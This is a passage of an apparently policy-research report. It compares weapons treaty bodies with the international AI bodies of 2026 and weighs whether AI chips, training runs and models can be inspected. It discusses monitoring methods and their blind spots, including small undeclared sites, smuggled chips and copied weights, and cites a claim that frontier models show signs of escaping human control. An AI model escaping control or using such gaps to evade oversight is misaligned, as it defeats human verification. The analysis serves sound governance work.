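The proposal passed because of the voting rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chair must defer a disputed vote for 24 hours while delegates look for consensus. If they fail, two thirds of the members "present and voting" can decide, and abstentions do not count. The proposal won 82 of the 106 votes cast, or 77 per cent. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 88. Only 42 per cent of the OPCW's 193 members voted for the decision, which applied to all of them.

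The decision's sponsors also had to avoid amending the convention, because a single "no" vote can defeat an amendment. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the text of the decision, relies instead on existing articles that let members decide any matter within the convention's scope and act to promote its purpose. According to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, opponents replied that naming the guilty party required an amendment. Russia argued that such a finding belonged to the Security Council, so in practice the legal dispute was about whether Russia would have a veto.

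The existing articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention left limited room to expand the OPCW's powers. The OPCW can act on its own initiative to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria. Elsewhere, it can help identify the attackers only if the state where the attack took place asks.

Members then had to vote on the money as well. In October the 2019 budget received 27 votes in the Executive Council, one short of the required two thirds of all 41 members. The full membership adopted it in November by 99 votes to 27, after what The Moscow Times (2018) described as the first request for a vote on an OPCW budget. The budget paid for a new team that was planned to have about ten specialists. The team found the Syrian Air Force responsible for several attacks, and in April 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to censure Syria, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical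 Weapons Violations*. However, creating the team also led countries that opposed its work to contest the budget, which members had previously adopted by consensus.

### A sensor network for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. By the end of 2025, 35 had done so. The other nine are the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed the treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not. Yet the signatories set up a preparatory organisation within two months, and its budgets from 1997 to 2025 totalled about USD 3.15 billion, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). About 80 per cent of that went to verification.

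The money paid for a worldwide network that monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. The treaty calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. At the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified and working, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The organisation had 325 staff and a yearly budget of USD 139.3 million.

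The network's seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017. Seismic readings alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, so the organisation also looks for radioactive xenon. A station in northern Canada detected the gas about two weeks after the 2006 test. The network found none after the 2009 test, but a station in Japan detected xenon almost two months after the February 2013 test.

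States have several reasons to pay for the monitoring network. Few could build one themselves, and those with their own sensors still gain readings from countries that would not admit their technicians. Other governments also accept evidence more easily from a neutral organisation. The stations intrude very little, since a seismometer does not reveal what goes on inside a laboratory. The data also have civilian uses. According to Findlay, the secretariat used the North Korean tests to show what it could do, and after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami it promoted the network as a source of early warnings, which helped to secure its funding.

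The treaty's uncertain status still limits what the CTBTO can do. It can rehearse on-site inspections, and plans a large exercise in Namibia for 2026, but it cannot carry out a real inspection until the treaty is in force. Under President George W. Bush, the United States kept paying for the sensors but not for preparing inspections. Support has also weakened recently. Members froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 figure, although many stations are ageing, and by the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected only about 84 per cent of that year's contributions, down from about 95 per cent the year before.

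The test-ban organisation mostly supports the lock-in view, although it looks like an exception. Its signatories did not add the monitoring network later, because the negotiators had already listed the stations in the treaty text and required the system to be ready when the treaty took effect. The BWC is in force but has no inspectors, because its text doesn't provide for any. A body's size seems to depend more on what negotiators write into the treaty than on whether the treaty is in force.

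### What the successful attempts had in common

The table compares these cases with the BWC on four conditions that may explain why some bodies grow.

| Attempt | Shock | Legal base | Decision rule | Powerful sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA powers, 1991–1997 | Iraq's hidden programme | Safeguards agreements that already covered all nuclear material | Board approved a model; each state then chose | United States and allies | Wider access in 144 states by 2025 |
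| IAEA budget, 2003 | North Korea and Iran | Yearly budget | Consensus by custom; a vote was possible | United States | Real increase of about a tenth |
| IAEA budget, 2008 | None | Yearly budget | Consensus by custom; a vote was possible | United States from 2009 | Far short of doubling |
| OPCW, 2018 | Syria and Salisbury | General articles on compliance | Two thirds of votes cast | Britain, United States, EU | Power to identify users |
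| Test-ban network, since 1996 | North Korean tests, after construction had begun | Stations listed in the treaty | Consensus sought, then two-thirds vote | Many; the United States pays without ratifying | 293 certified stations |
| BWC, since 1991 | Several | No council or inspectors | Consensus | United States from 2024 | Four posts, no inspections |

The BWC has had at least as many shocks as the others. Russia admitted the Soviet programme in 1992, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the COVID-19 pandemic later showed how much damage a disease could do, whatever its origin. The early revelations helped keep talks on inspection going, but the talks went on for years and collapsed in 2001. By contrast, the OPCW's members held the vote less than four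 months after the Salisbury poisoning.

How quickly governments can strengthen a treaty depends partly on whether it already has an organisation. At the IAEA, Hans Blix had a staff to draft proposals and a Board to consider them while governments were still alarmed. The Biological Weapons Convention had no permanent staff until 2006, so a government that wanted to respond to a scandal first had to persuade the others to start a negotiation. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States spent billions of dollars on defences at home.

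The BWC also has no general article on verification that a majority could reinterpret, so its supporters had little text to interpret more broadly. The nearest substitute, which lies outside the convention, is the UN Secretary-General's power to send experts to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks. The Secretary-General used it in Syria in 2013, but it covers only the use of weapons, not their secret production.

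So far, a powerful sponsor has not been enough either. The United States proposed an organisation for the BWC in December 2024, and the consensus rule has since let other members hold up even much smaller changes. Majority voting would not solve everything, because a BWC inspectorate could hardly check a laboratory in a country that refused to admit it, whereas the OPCW's new team could gather evidence about Syrian attacks without entering Syria. Another route is to let willing states accept inspection first, as the Additional Protocol does. Its record suggests that most governments might eventually join, but that some of those that worry the others most would stay out.

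Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially because shocks often create sponsors. None of the successes created an inspectorate where the founding treaty had provided for none, so the cases don't contradict that part of the lock-in view. But the IAEA and the OPCW both gained important powers that their members had once withheld, which contradicts the broader claim that a body stays about as weak as its founders made it.

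The most lasting part of a founding treaty may therefore be its provisions for changing the body later. These include a permanent staff, a council that meets regularly, broadly worded powers and a decision rule that prevents any one member from blocking changes. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are one example. An AI body could start with a small budget and few inspectors and still grow if its members agreed on such provisions at the outset. Without them, even a disaster might lead only to more negotiation rather than a stronger body.

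## The international AI bodies of 2026 and what they have been given

At the end of 2026, no international AI body had the right to inspect anything. The United Nations had a scientific panel and a yearly discussion meeting. China had founded an organisation for AI cooperation, but it had not started work. About ten governments linked their national testing institutes through an informal network. None of the four had published a budget.

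Only the Chinese-led organisation is based on its own treaty. Another treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in 2024, but no state had ratified it by August 2026, according to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026).

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI, without telling governments what to do. They are not allowed to cover military AI.

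The UN picked the AI panel's members from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that the AI panel most resembles, took almost two years to produce its first report. Bengio warned that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

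The General Assembly gave the panel no money. It asked the Secretary-General to support the work "within existing resources and mandates" and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute, provided the gifts were public. When António Guterres presented his nominees in February 2026, a journalist pointed out that the UN had no resources and was talking about running out of money in July. Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

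He was right to the extent that donors came forward. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) lists them as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on a technology fortune. But the panel's report does not give the amounts or conditions, or distinguish cash from in-kind support, so outsiders cannot work out what the panel costs.

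The panel's secretariat also depends on other organisations. The UN's digital technology office coordinates it, and the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO supply some of the staff. The UN has not published how many people work in the secretariat. Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation between the scientists and the digital office, which has its own policies to promote. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings do not need UN approval.

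That is more freedom than the IPCC has, since governments approve its main summaries line by line. This process is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but a government that has argued over every sentence finds the result harder to disown. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by a former negotiator for developing countries, likewise argues that such panels lose authority unless they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

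Access to information is probably a worse problem than money. Panel members can read research and consult outside experts, but they cannot make a company show them anything. As a result, Tucker and colleagues argue, the panel's report relies heavily on evidence from AI developers and people close to them, even as it warns against letting developers assess their own systems. The panel does not even receive mandatory declarations like those the IAEA could check in Iraq before 1991.

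The panel's dependence on donors has already caused trouble. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. A panel funded by all UN members would be less open to accusations of capture. The ties do not make the panel's findings wrong, however, and Tucker and colleagues stress that they have seen no evidence of capture.

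The General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether to continue the panel. The BWC's support unit also needs periodic renewal, but a single government can block that, whereas the General Assembly can decide by vote. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, the Associated Press reported. The United States can therefore refuse to fund the panel or cooperate with it, but probably cannot close it.

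### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days a year for all UN members, as well as companies, researchers and campaigners. The panel presents its report there. The two co-chairs write a summary in their own name, and governments do not negotiate a text. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Before the 2027 review, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

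*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced several initiatives at the Geneva meeting, including a Global Fund for AI. In February he had suggested a target of USD 3 billion for the fund, to help developing countries acquire skills, data and computing power. That would be more than a thousand times the BWC's yearly budget, but it would pay for access to AI, not oversight of it. The IAEA and the OPCW also offered technology to attract members, but those members accepted inspection in return, which the fund does not require.

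### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Eight more had joined by August, including Iran and Vietnam, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European office that follows Chinese standards policy. The briefing's list does not include India or any member of the G7 or the European Union.

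WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November, when Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China had been the first to ratify. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, which lets the organisation start early. But Magliveras warns that if only three states have joined, two make a quorum, and if one of those two abstains, the other can decide alone.

The WAICO agreement provides for a secretariat and a council of all members. The council must try to reach consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 38 founders ratify, a quorum will be 26 members, and 18 votes will always be enough at a meeting of that size. A single objector therefore cannot freeze WAICO's budget the way one can freeze the BWC's.

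WAICO's members will pay yearly contributions, but it has not published a budget or a scale for them. The scale will build on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, where the highest class pays 100 times as much as the least developed countries. On the UN's ordinary scale, the largest payer owes 22,000 times as much as the smallest. A flatter scale would make WAICO less dependent on China's dues, but its poorest members would have to pay more, and the council may adjust the scale for their ability to pay. WAICO can also earn money from projects and take gifts from companies, individuals and other outsiders if the council approves. China could therefore pay for much of the work without raising its assessed share.

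The organisation's tasks are to train people, match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, encourage open-source software and bring national rules and standards closer together. Its founding agreement covers only civilian AI. Its stated purposes include dealing with AI's risks, but according to Magliveras's article-by-article account, nobody is required to declare anything or admit inspectors. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report by China's state news agency, Sun and Zhou (2026) reassure readers that joining will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development.

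Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually issue binding rules, which UN negotiators would find hard to ignore. The council's voting rule makes that possible, but most members joined to get technology, and few have companies that such rules would restrict. A rule on the most advanced models would mainly affect China, which is unlikely to let an organisation it founded regulate Chinese companies while American ones remain outside it.

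### The network of national institutes

The bodies that test advanced AI models belong to national governments. An international network of AI safety institutes was formed in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China has its own counterpart to these institutes but was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

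The network has no treaty or secretariat of its own and no published common budget. Its members compare methods and run joint tests. In these tests, several institutes examine the same model, often in different languages, to see how much the results depend on who runs them. This is useful groundwork for an international inspectorate, which would need tests whose results rival governments accept.

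Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest member, had a budget of GBP 66 million (roughly EUR 75 million) a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget was about nine tenths of what 193 states pay for the OPCW. Australia's small institute has AUD 29.9 million over four years, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. That is about USD 5 million a year, more than twice the BWC's budget. Governments are evidently able to fund AI safety when they control the staff and keep the results.

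The institutes get most of their access by agreement with companies. An Australian memorandum with the AI company Anthropic, for example, provides for joint safety evaluations with the Australian institute, alongside those of the United States, Britain and Japan. Companies can give evaluators much more access than the UN panel has, sometimes before releasing a model, but they can also refuse testing or limit what is tested. Foreign governments also have little reason to trust an American or British institute's verdict on a company from the institute's own country.

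### How the bodies compare

| Body | Members | Yearly budget | Staff | Access to information | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None published; UN resources and donations | Number not published; drawn from several UN bodies | Existing research | None in its founding resolution |
| Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members and outside groups | None published | Shared with the panel | What participants choose to share | No decisions; co-chairs write a summary |
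| WAICO | 38 founding members | None published | Leadership not settled in August 2026 | What members choose to share | Consensus sought, then two-thirds vote |
| Network of institutes | 10 founding members | None published | No secretariat; Britain coordinates | Mostly agreements with companies | Agreement among members |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, for comparison | One government | GBP 66 million (2025) | Over 100 technical staff | Agreements with companies | British government decides |

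The UN panel most resembles the IPCC in its first year, with eminent scientists, a small borrowed office and no power to gather its own data. The IPCC became highly influential without inspecting power stations, partly because independent scientists can measure the atmosphere, but they cannot measure an unreleased AI model in the same way. The IPCC's influence did not bring it secure funding. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported that in November 2026, 38 years after the IPCC's creation, scientists working on its reports warned of a funding crunch in an open letter.

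The Dialogue resembles the annual meetings that BWC members began in 2003, after their inspection protocol failed. Those meetings led to a small support unit but not to inspections, so regular discussion alone may not turn the Dialogue into a larger body.

WAICO has most in common with the IAEA of 1957. Both began by promising the benefits of a technology to countries that lacked it, under the sponsorship of a power that led the field. The IAEA also had little to inspect at first, but its Statute already authorised safeguards, so when the superpowers wanted inspectors in the 1960s, they had an agency that could employ them. WAICO has the council, permanent staff and voting rule that helped older bodies grow, but its members would have to add a legal basis for inspections if they wanted them. The IAEA also had both superpowers as members from the beginning.

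The best precedent for the network of institutes is a group of seismologists that governments set up at the Geneva disarmament talks in 1976, twenty years before the nuclear test-ban treaty. The group designed a system for exchanging data from national stations and rehearsed it in worldwide trials. When negotiators agreed to a treaty, they could base its monitoring network on methods that already worked. But the seismologists came from both sides of the Cold War, while the institutes' network began among the United States and friendly countries, so its methods have not been tested between rivals in the same way.

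None of the AI bodies is much like the OPCW, which began inspections in 1997, the year it opened.

### Pledges from Paris and Manchester

Governments also made political commitments in November 2026, but none created a new body. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk.

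The alerts are the most practical part. But as with the BWC's yearly reports, some signatories may send nothing if nobody is responsible for reminding them. A few staff could collect AI incident reports and ask about gaps, but the signatories have not published a budget for this.

Two weeks later Guterres asked all countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with international oversight to keep humans in control, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the work. The deadline is also very ambitious, given that governments put chemical weapons on the agenda of the Geneva disarmament talks in 1968 but did not finish negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1992.

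On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He wants to negotiate it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Call because the United States, China and India all belong to it. But it works by consensus, has no permanent secretariat, and rotates its presidency every year. Unless the compact assigns the independent checks to an existing organisation or creates a new one, nobody will be responsible for them once Britain's presidency ends.

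### Calls for a stronger body

By September 2026, a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general had called for AI regulation akin to that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Regulation modelled on the IAEA would be less demanding than this sounds. The agency's safeguards mostly bind countries without nuclear weapons, so an equivalent for AI would inspect every country except the United States and China.

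A week later, on 23 September, the Security Council held a meeting on AI and international security, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed members. The Council can impose binding obligations on every country, which no AI body can do. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it could hardly act against either.

The Lowy Institute article, published five days after that meeting, argued for a multilateral body to verify limits on AI development. It suggested that countries without leading AI companies should help build one, because they have no companies of their own to protect. Australia played a similar role in 1996, when a single state was blocking the test-ban treaty in negotiations that required consensus. Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by a vote. The Assembly adopted the treaty, but it is still not in force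 because some of the states that must ratify it have refused. An AI treaty adopted by a majority over American or Chinese objections would face the same difficulty.

The United States has opposed giving international bodies authority over AI. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that the administration rejected global governance of AI. But the administration has been willing to control AI companies itself. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June the Commerce Department used export rules to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, and let them return after 18 days. A government that can switch off its companies' models everywhere has less need of an international body to restrain them, though it would need one to find out what Chinese companies were doing.

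China says it wants global governance, under the UN and through WAICO. At WAICO's launch, Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Chinese officials stress equal access to the technology and respect for national sovereignty. This position appeals to many developing countries and also gives China a reason to refuse intrusive inspection. Official Chinese views of the danger may be changing. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

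The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on wide-ranging nuclear inspections only when both feared that the bomb would spread to other countries. The Qiushi essay and the American shutdown of June suggest that Washington and Beijing now both see serious dangers in AI, but neither has publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

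## Whether AI development can be inspected as chemicals and uranium are

Governments would want to know what foreign inspectors could learn in their data centres and what inspectors could miss in a rival's. People disagree about the prospects for inspection depending on how they explain the differences between treaty bodies. On the technical view, an AI inspectorate could grow large if AI development resembles uranium enrichment, but if it resembles microbiology, AI would probably end up with a body like the BWC's small support unit. People who favour the political explanation expect governments to find a method of inspection once they want one, as they did for chemical plants. The lawyers care more about giving inspectors a right of entry before anyone has perfected the method.

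Vaynman and Volpe's two variables are how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use of a technology and how widely people use it. They help with AI if the first is changed to how easily outsiders can tell permitted from forbidden work, whoever does it. An AI inspector would mostly need to make that distinction, because much of the worry about AI concerns civilian companies whose systems might escape control or help someone build a weapon. The results differ for chips and data centres, for the training runs that produce a model, and for finished models.

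### Chips and data centres

Developers train AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together in one building. Very few companies can make these chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A factory for such chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. Uranium, by comparison, comes from mines in more than a dozen countries.

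Large data centres are also hard to hide. Satellites can reliably detect those that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick. These sites are recognisable because their cooling equipment looks out of place on such small buildings. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A government that tried to hide a site could probably conceal a larger one.

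If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered site, they would only have to search for chips made before the treaty, but that stock is already large. Public sources trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. These would fill a hundred 10-megawatt sites, although there is no evidence that anyone has gathered them for that purpose. Smugglers also evade existing controls on chip sales. Gomes (2026) recounts in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least USD 160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At perhaps USD 30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips.

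Chips and large data centres can be inspected much as chemical plants are, as long as dangerous work needs sites of about 10 megawatts or more. Data centres are used throughout the economy, and the same chips can be used to train a model or to answer a bank's customers. This is less of an obstacle than wide use is in biology, because an inspector can count chips and read power meters without seeing anyone's data. By the figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. If the two inspected each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty, they would cover roughly nine tenths of it.

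### Training runs

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. From outside, a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one, so inspectors would need evidence from inside the data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. The table lists the methods that matter most for a treaty.

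| Method | What it could do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Count chips and check whether they are running | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Reveal heavy computing, but not its purpose | Usable now for rough detection |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Show who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Tell training from other work | Usable now if the host cooperates |
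| Chip registry | Record each chip's owner and site | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | Count the operations each chip performs | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Show that a declared run produced a given model | Needs research |
| Remote off-switches | Stop chips that lack a valid licence | Needs research; politically doubtful |
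| Joint approval by several governments | Block a large run until all have agreed | Speculative |

The methods a treaty most needs are among the least mature. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough as companies replaced old chips. If work started at the beginning of 2027, a treaty that depended on these meters could not work properly before the middle of 2032. By then chip production may be less concentrated, because China is investing heavily in its own chipmaking.

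A faster approach is to monitor the data centre's connections rather than its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, proposes that inspectors record all traffic in and out of a data centre as time-stamped hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but can't be used to reconstruct them. If the inspectors later asked about a particular hour, the operator would have to show that the work it declared matches the recorded traffic. The inspectors could then check the declaration without keeping a copy of the company's secrets.

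Inspectors could check a random sample of an operator's computing time rather than every hour. Suppose an operator spends 5 per cent of its computing time on forbidden work, and that a check on any of that time exposes it. Sixty random checks would then have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching the operator. But the method does not cover undeclared sites, and real checks would sometimes miss a violation.

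*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would, as a fallback, require owners to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors could not establish. Inspectors would then check that the chips stayed off. This is technically simple, but every weakness in the inspection method would cause large commercial losses, so governments with big AI industries would be reluctant to sign.

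Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, while the use of AI is much more widespread. Training seems to resemble nuclear technology in being hard to judge from outside but concentrated in a few places. Inspection is probably feasible at declared sites whose owners cooperate, but nobody has shown that it would work against a government determined to cheat. Chemical inspection was in a similar position in the mid-1980s, before governments and companies tested it in working plants.

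### Finished models

A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights. Someone can steal a copy and leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Many developers also publish their weights for anyone to download. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, hosted more than two million models by 2025, according to Gomes. Developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Ansari notes that adapting a model usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it.

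Running a powerful model for many users still takes a lot of chips, which inspectors can look for. But this safeguard is weakening. The price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024.

The same model can write software for a bank or for an army, and people in almost every industry use such models. Finished models therefore fall into Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" along with modern biotechnology. Evaluators can test a model that a company gives them, as the national institutes do, but cannot confirm that no other copy exists. A treaty that relied on inspecting finished models would probably resemble the BWC, with voluntary reports and little checking. Gomes concludes that governments should instead control the hardware that models run on, with help from an international body somewhat like the IAEA.

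### How better algorithms make inspection harder

Inspecting compute works well only while dangerous abilities need a lot of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer reports that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations (the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform) to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026).

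A 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40 per cent of that speed the site would perform 4 × 10^18 a second. Satellites would probably find this site. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed by two thirds each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, then two years later a site with about 1,100 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time. From above, that smaller site would look like an ordinary commercial building.

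The number of places to check would also grow. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres drew more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts. At the OPCW's pace of 210 industry inspections a year, inspectors would need between 19 months and just over six years to visit every site above 10 megawatts once, and at least 47 years to visit every site above 0.1 megawatts.

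People who want a treaty therefore disagree about where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. The strictest, the draft treaty that would switch off unverified chips, would also have inspectors monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a threshold far below what a satellite can detect.

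IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a legal threshold of 10^26 operations would by itself miss some capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10^25, the figure European Union law already uses. McCandlish acknowledged that AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders had been setting thresholds without knowing which models would be covered.

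*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and that the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov added that the effect on a treaty depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. That is right, but the amount will keep falling as algorithms improve. Inspecting compute could therefore give some years in which to make AI safer, but it could not work indefinitely.

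A treaty could limit models' ability directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Better algorithms would not make such a limit outdated in the same way. But as Kaplan points out, the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. An inspector also cannot determine a model's loss from its electricity use. Someone would have to test the company's unreleased model on agreed text, which means more access to the company's secrets.

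### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need an authority like the IAEA that could inspect systems, require audits and test whether companies met safety standards. They also suggested tracking compute and energy use.

Academic proposals from the same year were more varied. Lewis Ho and colleagues described four kinds of institution, which would build scientific agreement, set and monitor standards, spread access to AI, or carry out safety research. Only the one that monitored standards would need anything like IAEA inspectors. Robert Trager and colleagues wanted an international organisation to certify each country's regulation of AI, much as a UN agency audits countries' aviation safety. National regulators would then inspect the companies, and certified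 countries could refuse some imports from uncertified ones. Such an organisation would be cheaper to run, but it would depend on national regulators, including those in the US and China, being honest about companies in their own countries.

Critics reply that the comparison with nuclear technology is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and lists the main objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can also warn against policies that would fail. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that inspectors could check an AI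 company.

Supporters cite the IAEA as a model for controlling a scarce ingredient, with chips in place of uranium. They cite the OPCW as evidence that inspectors can work in private industry without exposing trade secrets. Critics tend to point to the BWC, or to governments that shut inspectors out. Both sides are partly right, because supporters are mostly thinking of chips and critics of software. An "IAEA for AI" that counted chips and checked large training runs would be much more realistic than one that tried to track every model.

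Wasil and colleagues take a middle position. They treat verification as essential to any agreement, and expect governments to accept more openness the more danger they see. In a later article, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), Wasil cautions that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the nuclear danger obvious before the IAEA existed, whereas experts still argued about AI. He also uses Iran and Syria to show that an inspectorate cannot enforce its findings if great powers disagree. Wasil would still want inspectors if countries agreed to confine the most dangerous research to a joint laboratory, to check for secret projects elsewhere. The agreement would only have to last long enough for the laboratory to learn how to control dangerous AI systems.

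*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sets aside the question of a new agency and examines 24 of the IAEA's tools separately. One is a database of news, research papers and company announcements, which IAEA analysts compare with what governments declare. Krawec thinks independent researchers could quickly build one for AI without any government's permission. He rates voluntary reporting as medium, because it depends on the companies, and a full list of the hardware in each data centre as low, because no central body exists to demand it. The low rating is therefore little evidence that chips are hard to count, and it is as much an argument for creating a body as against creating one.

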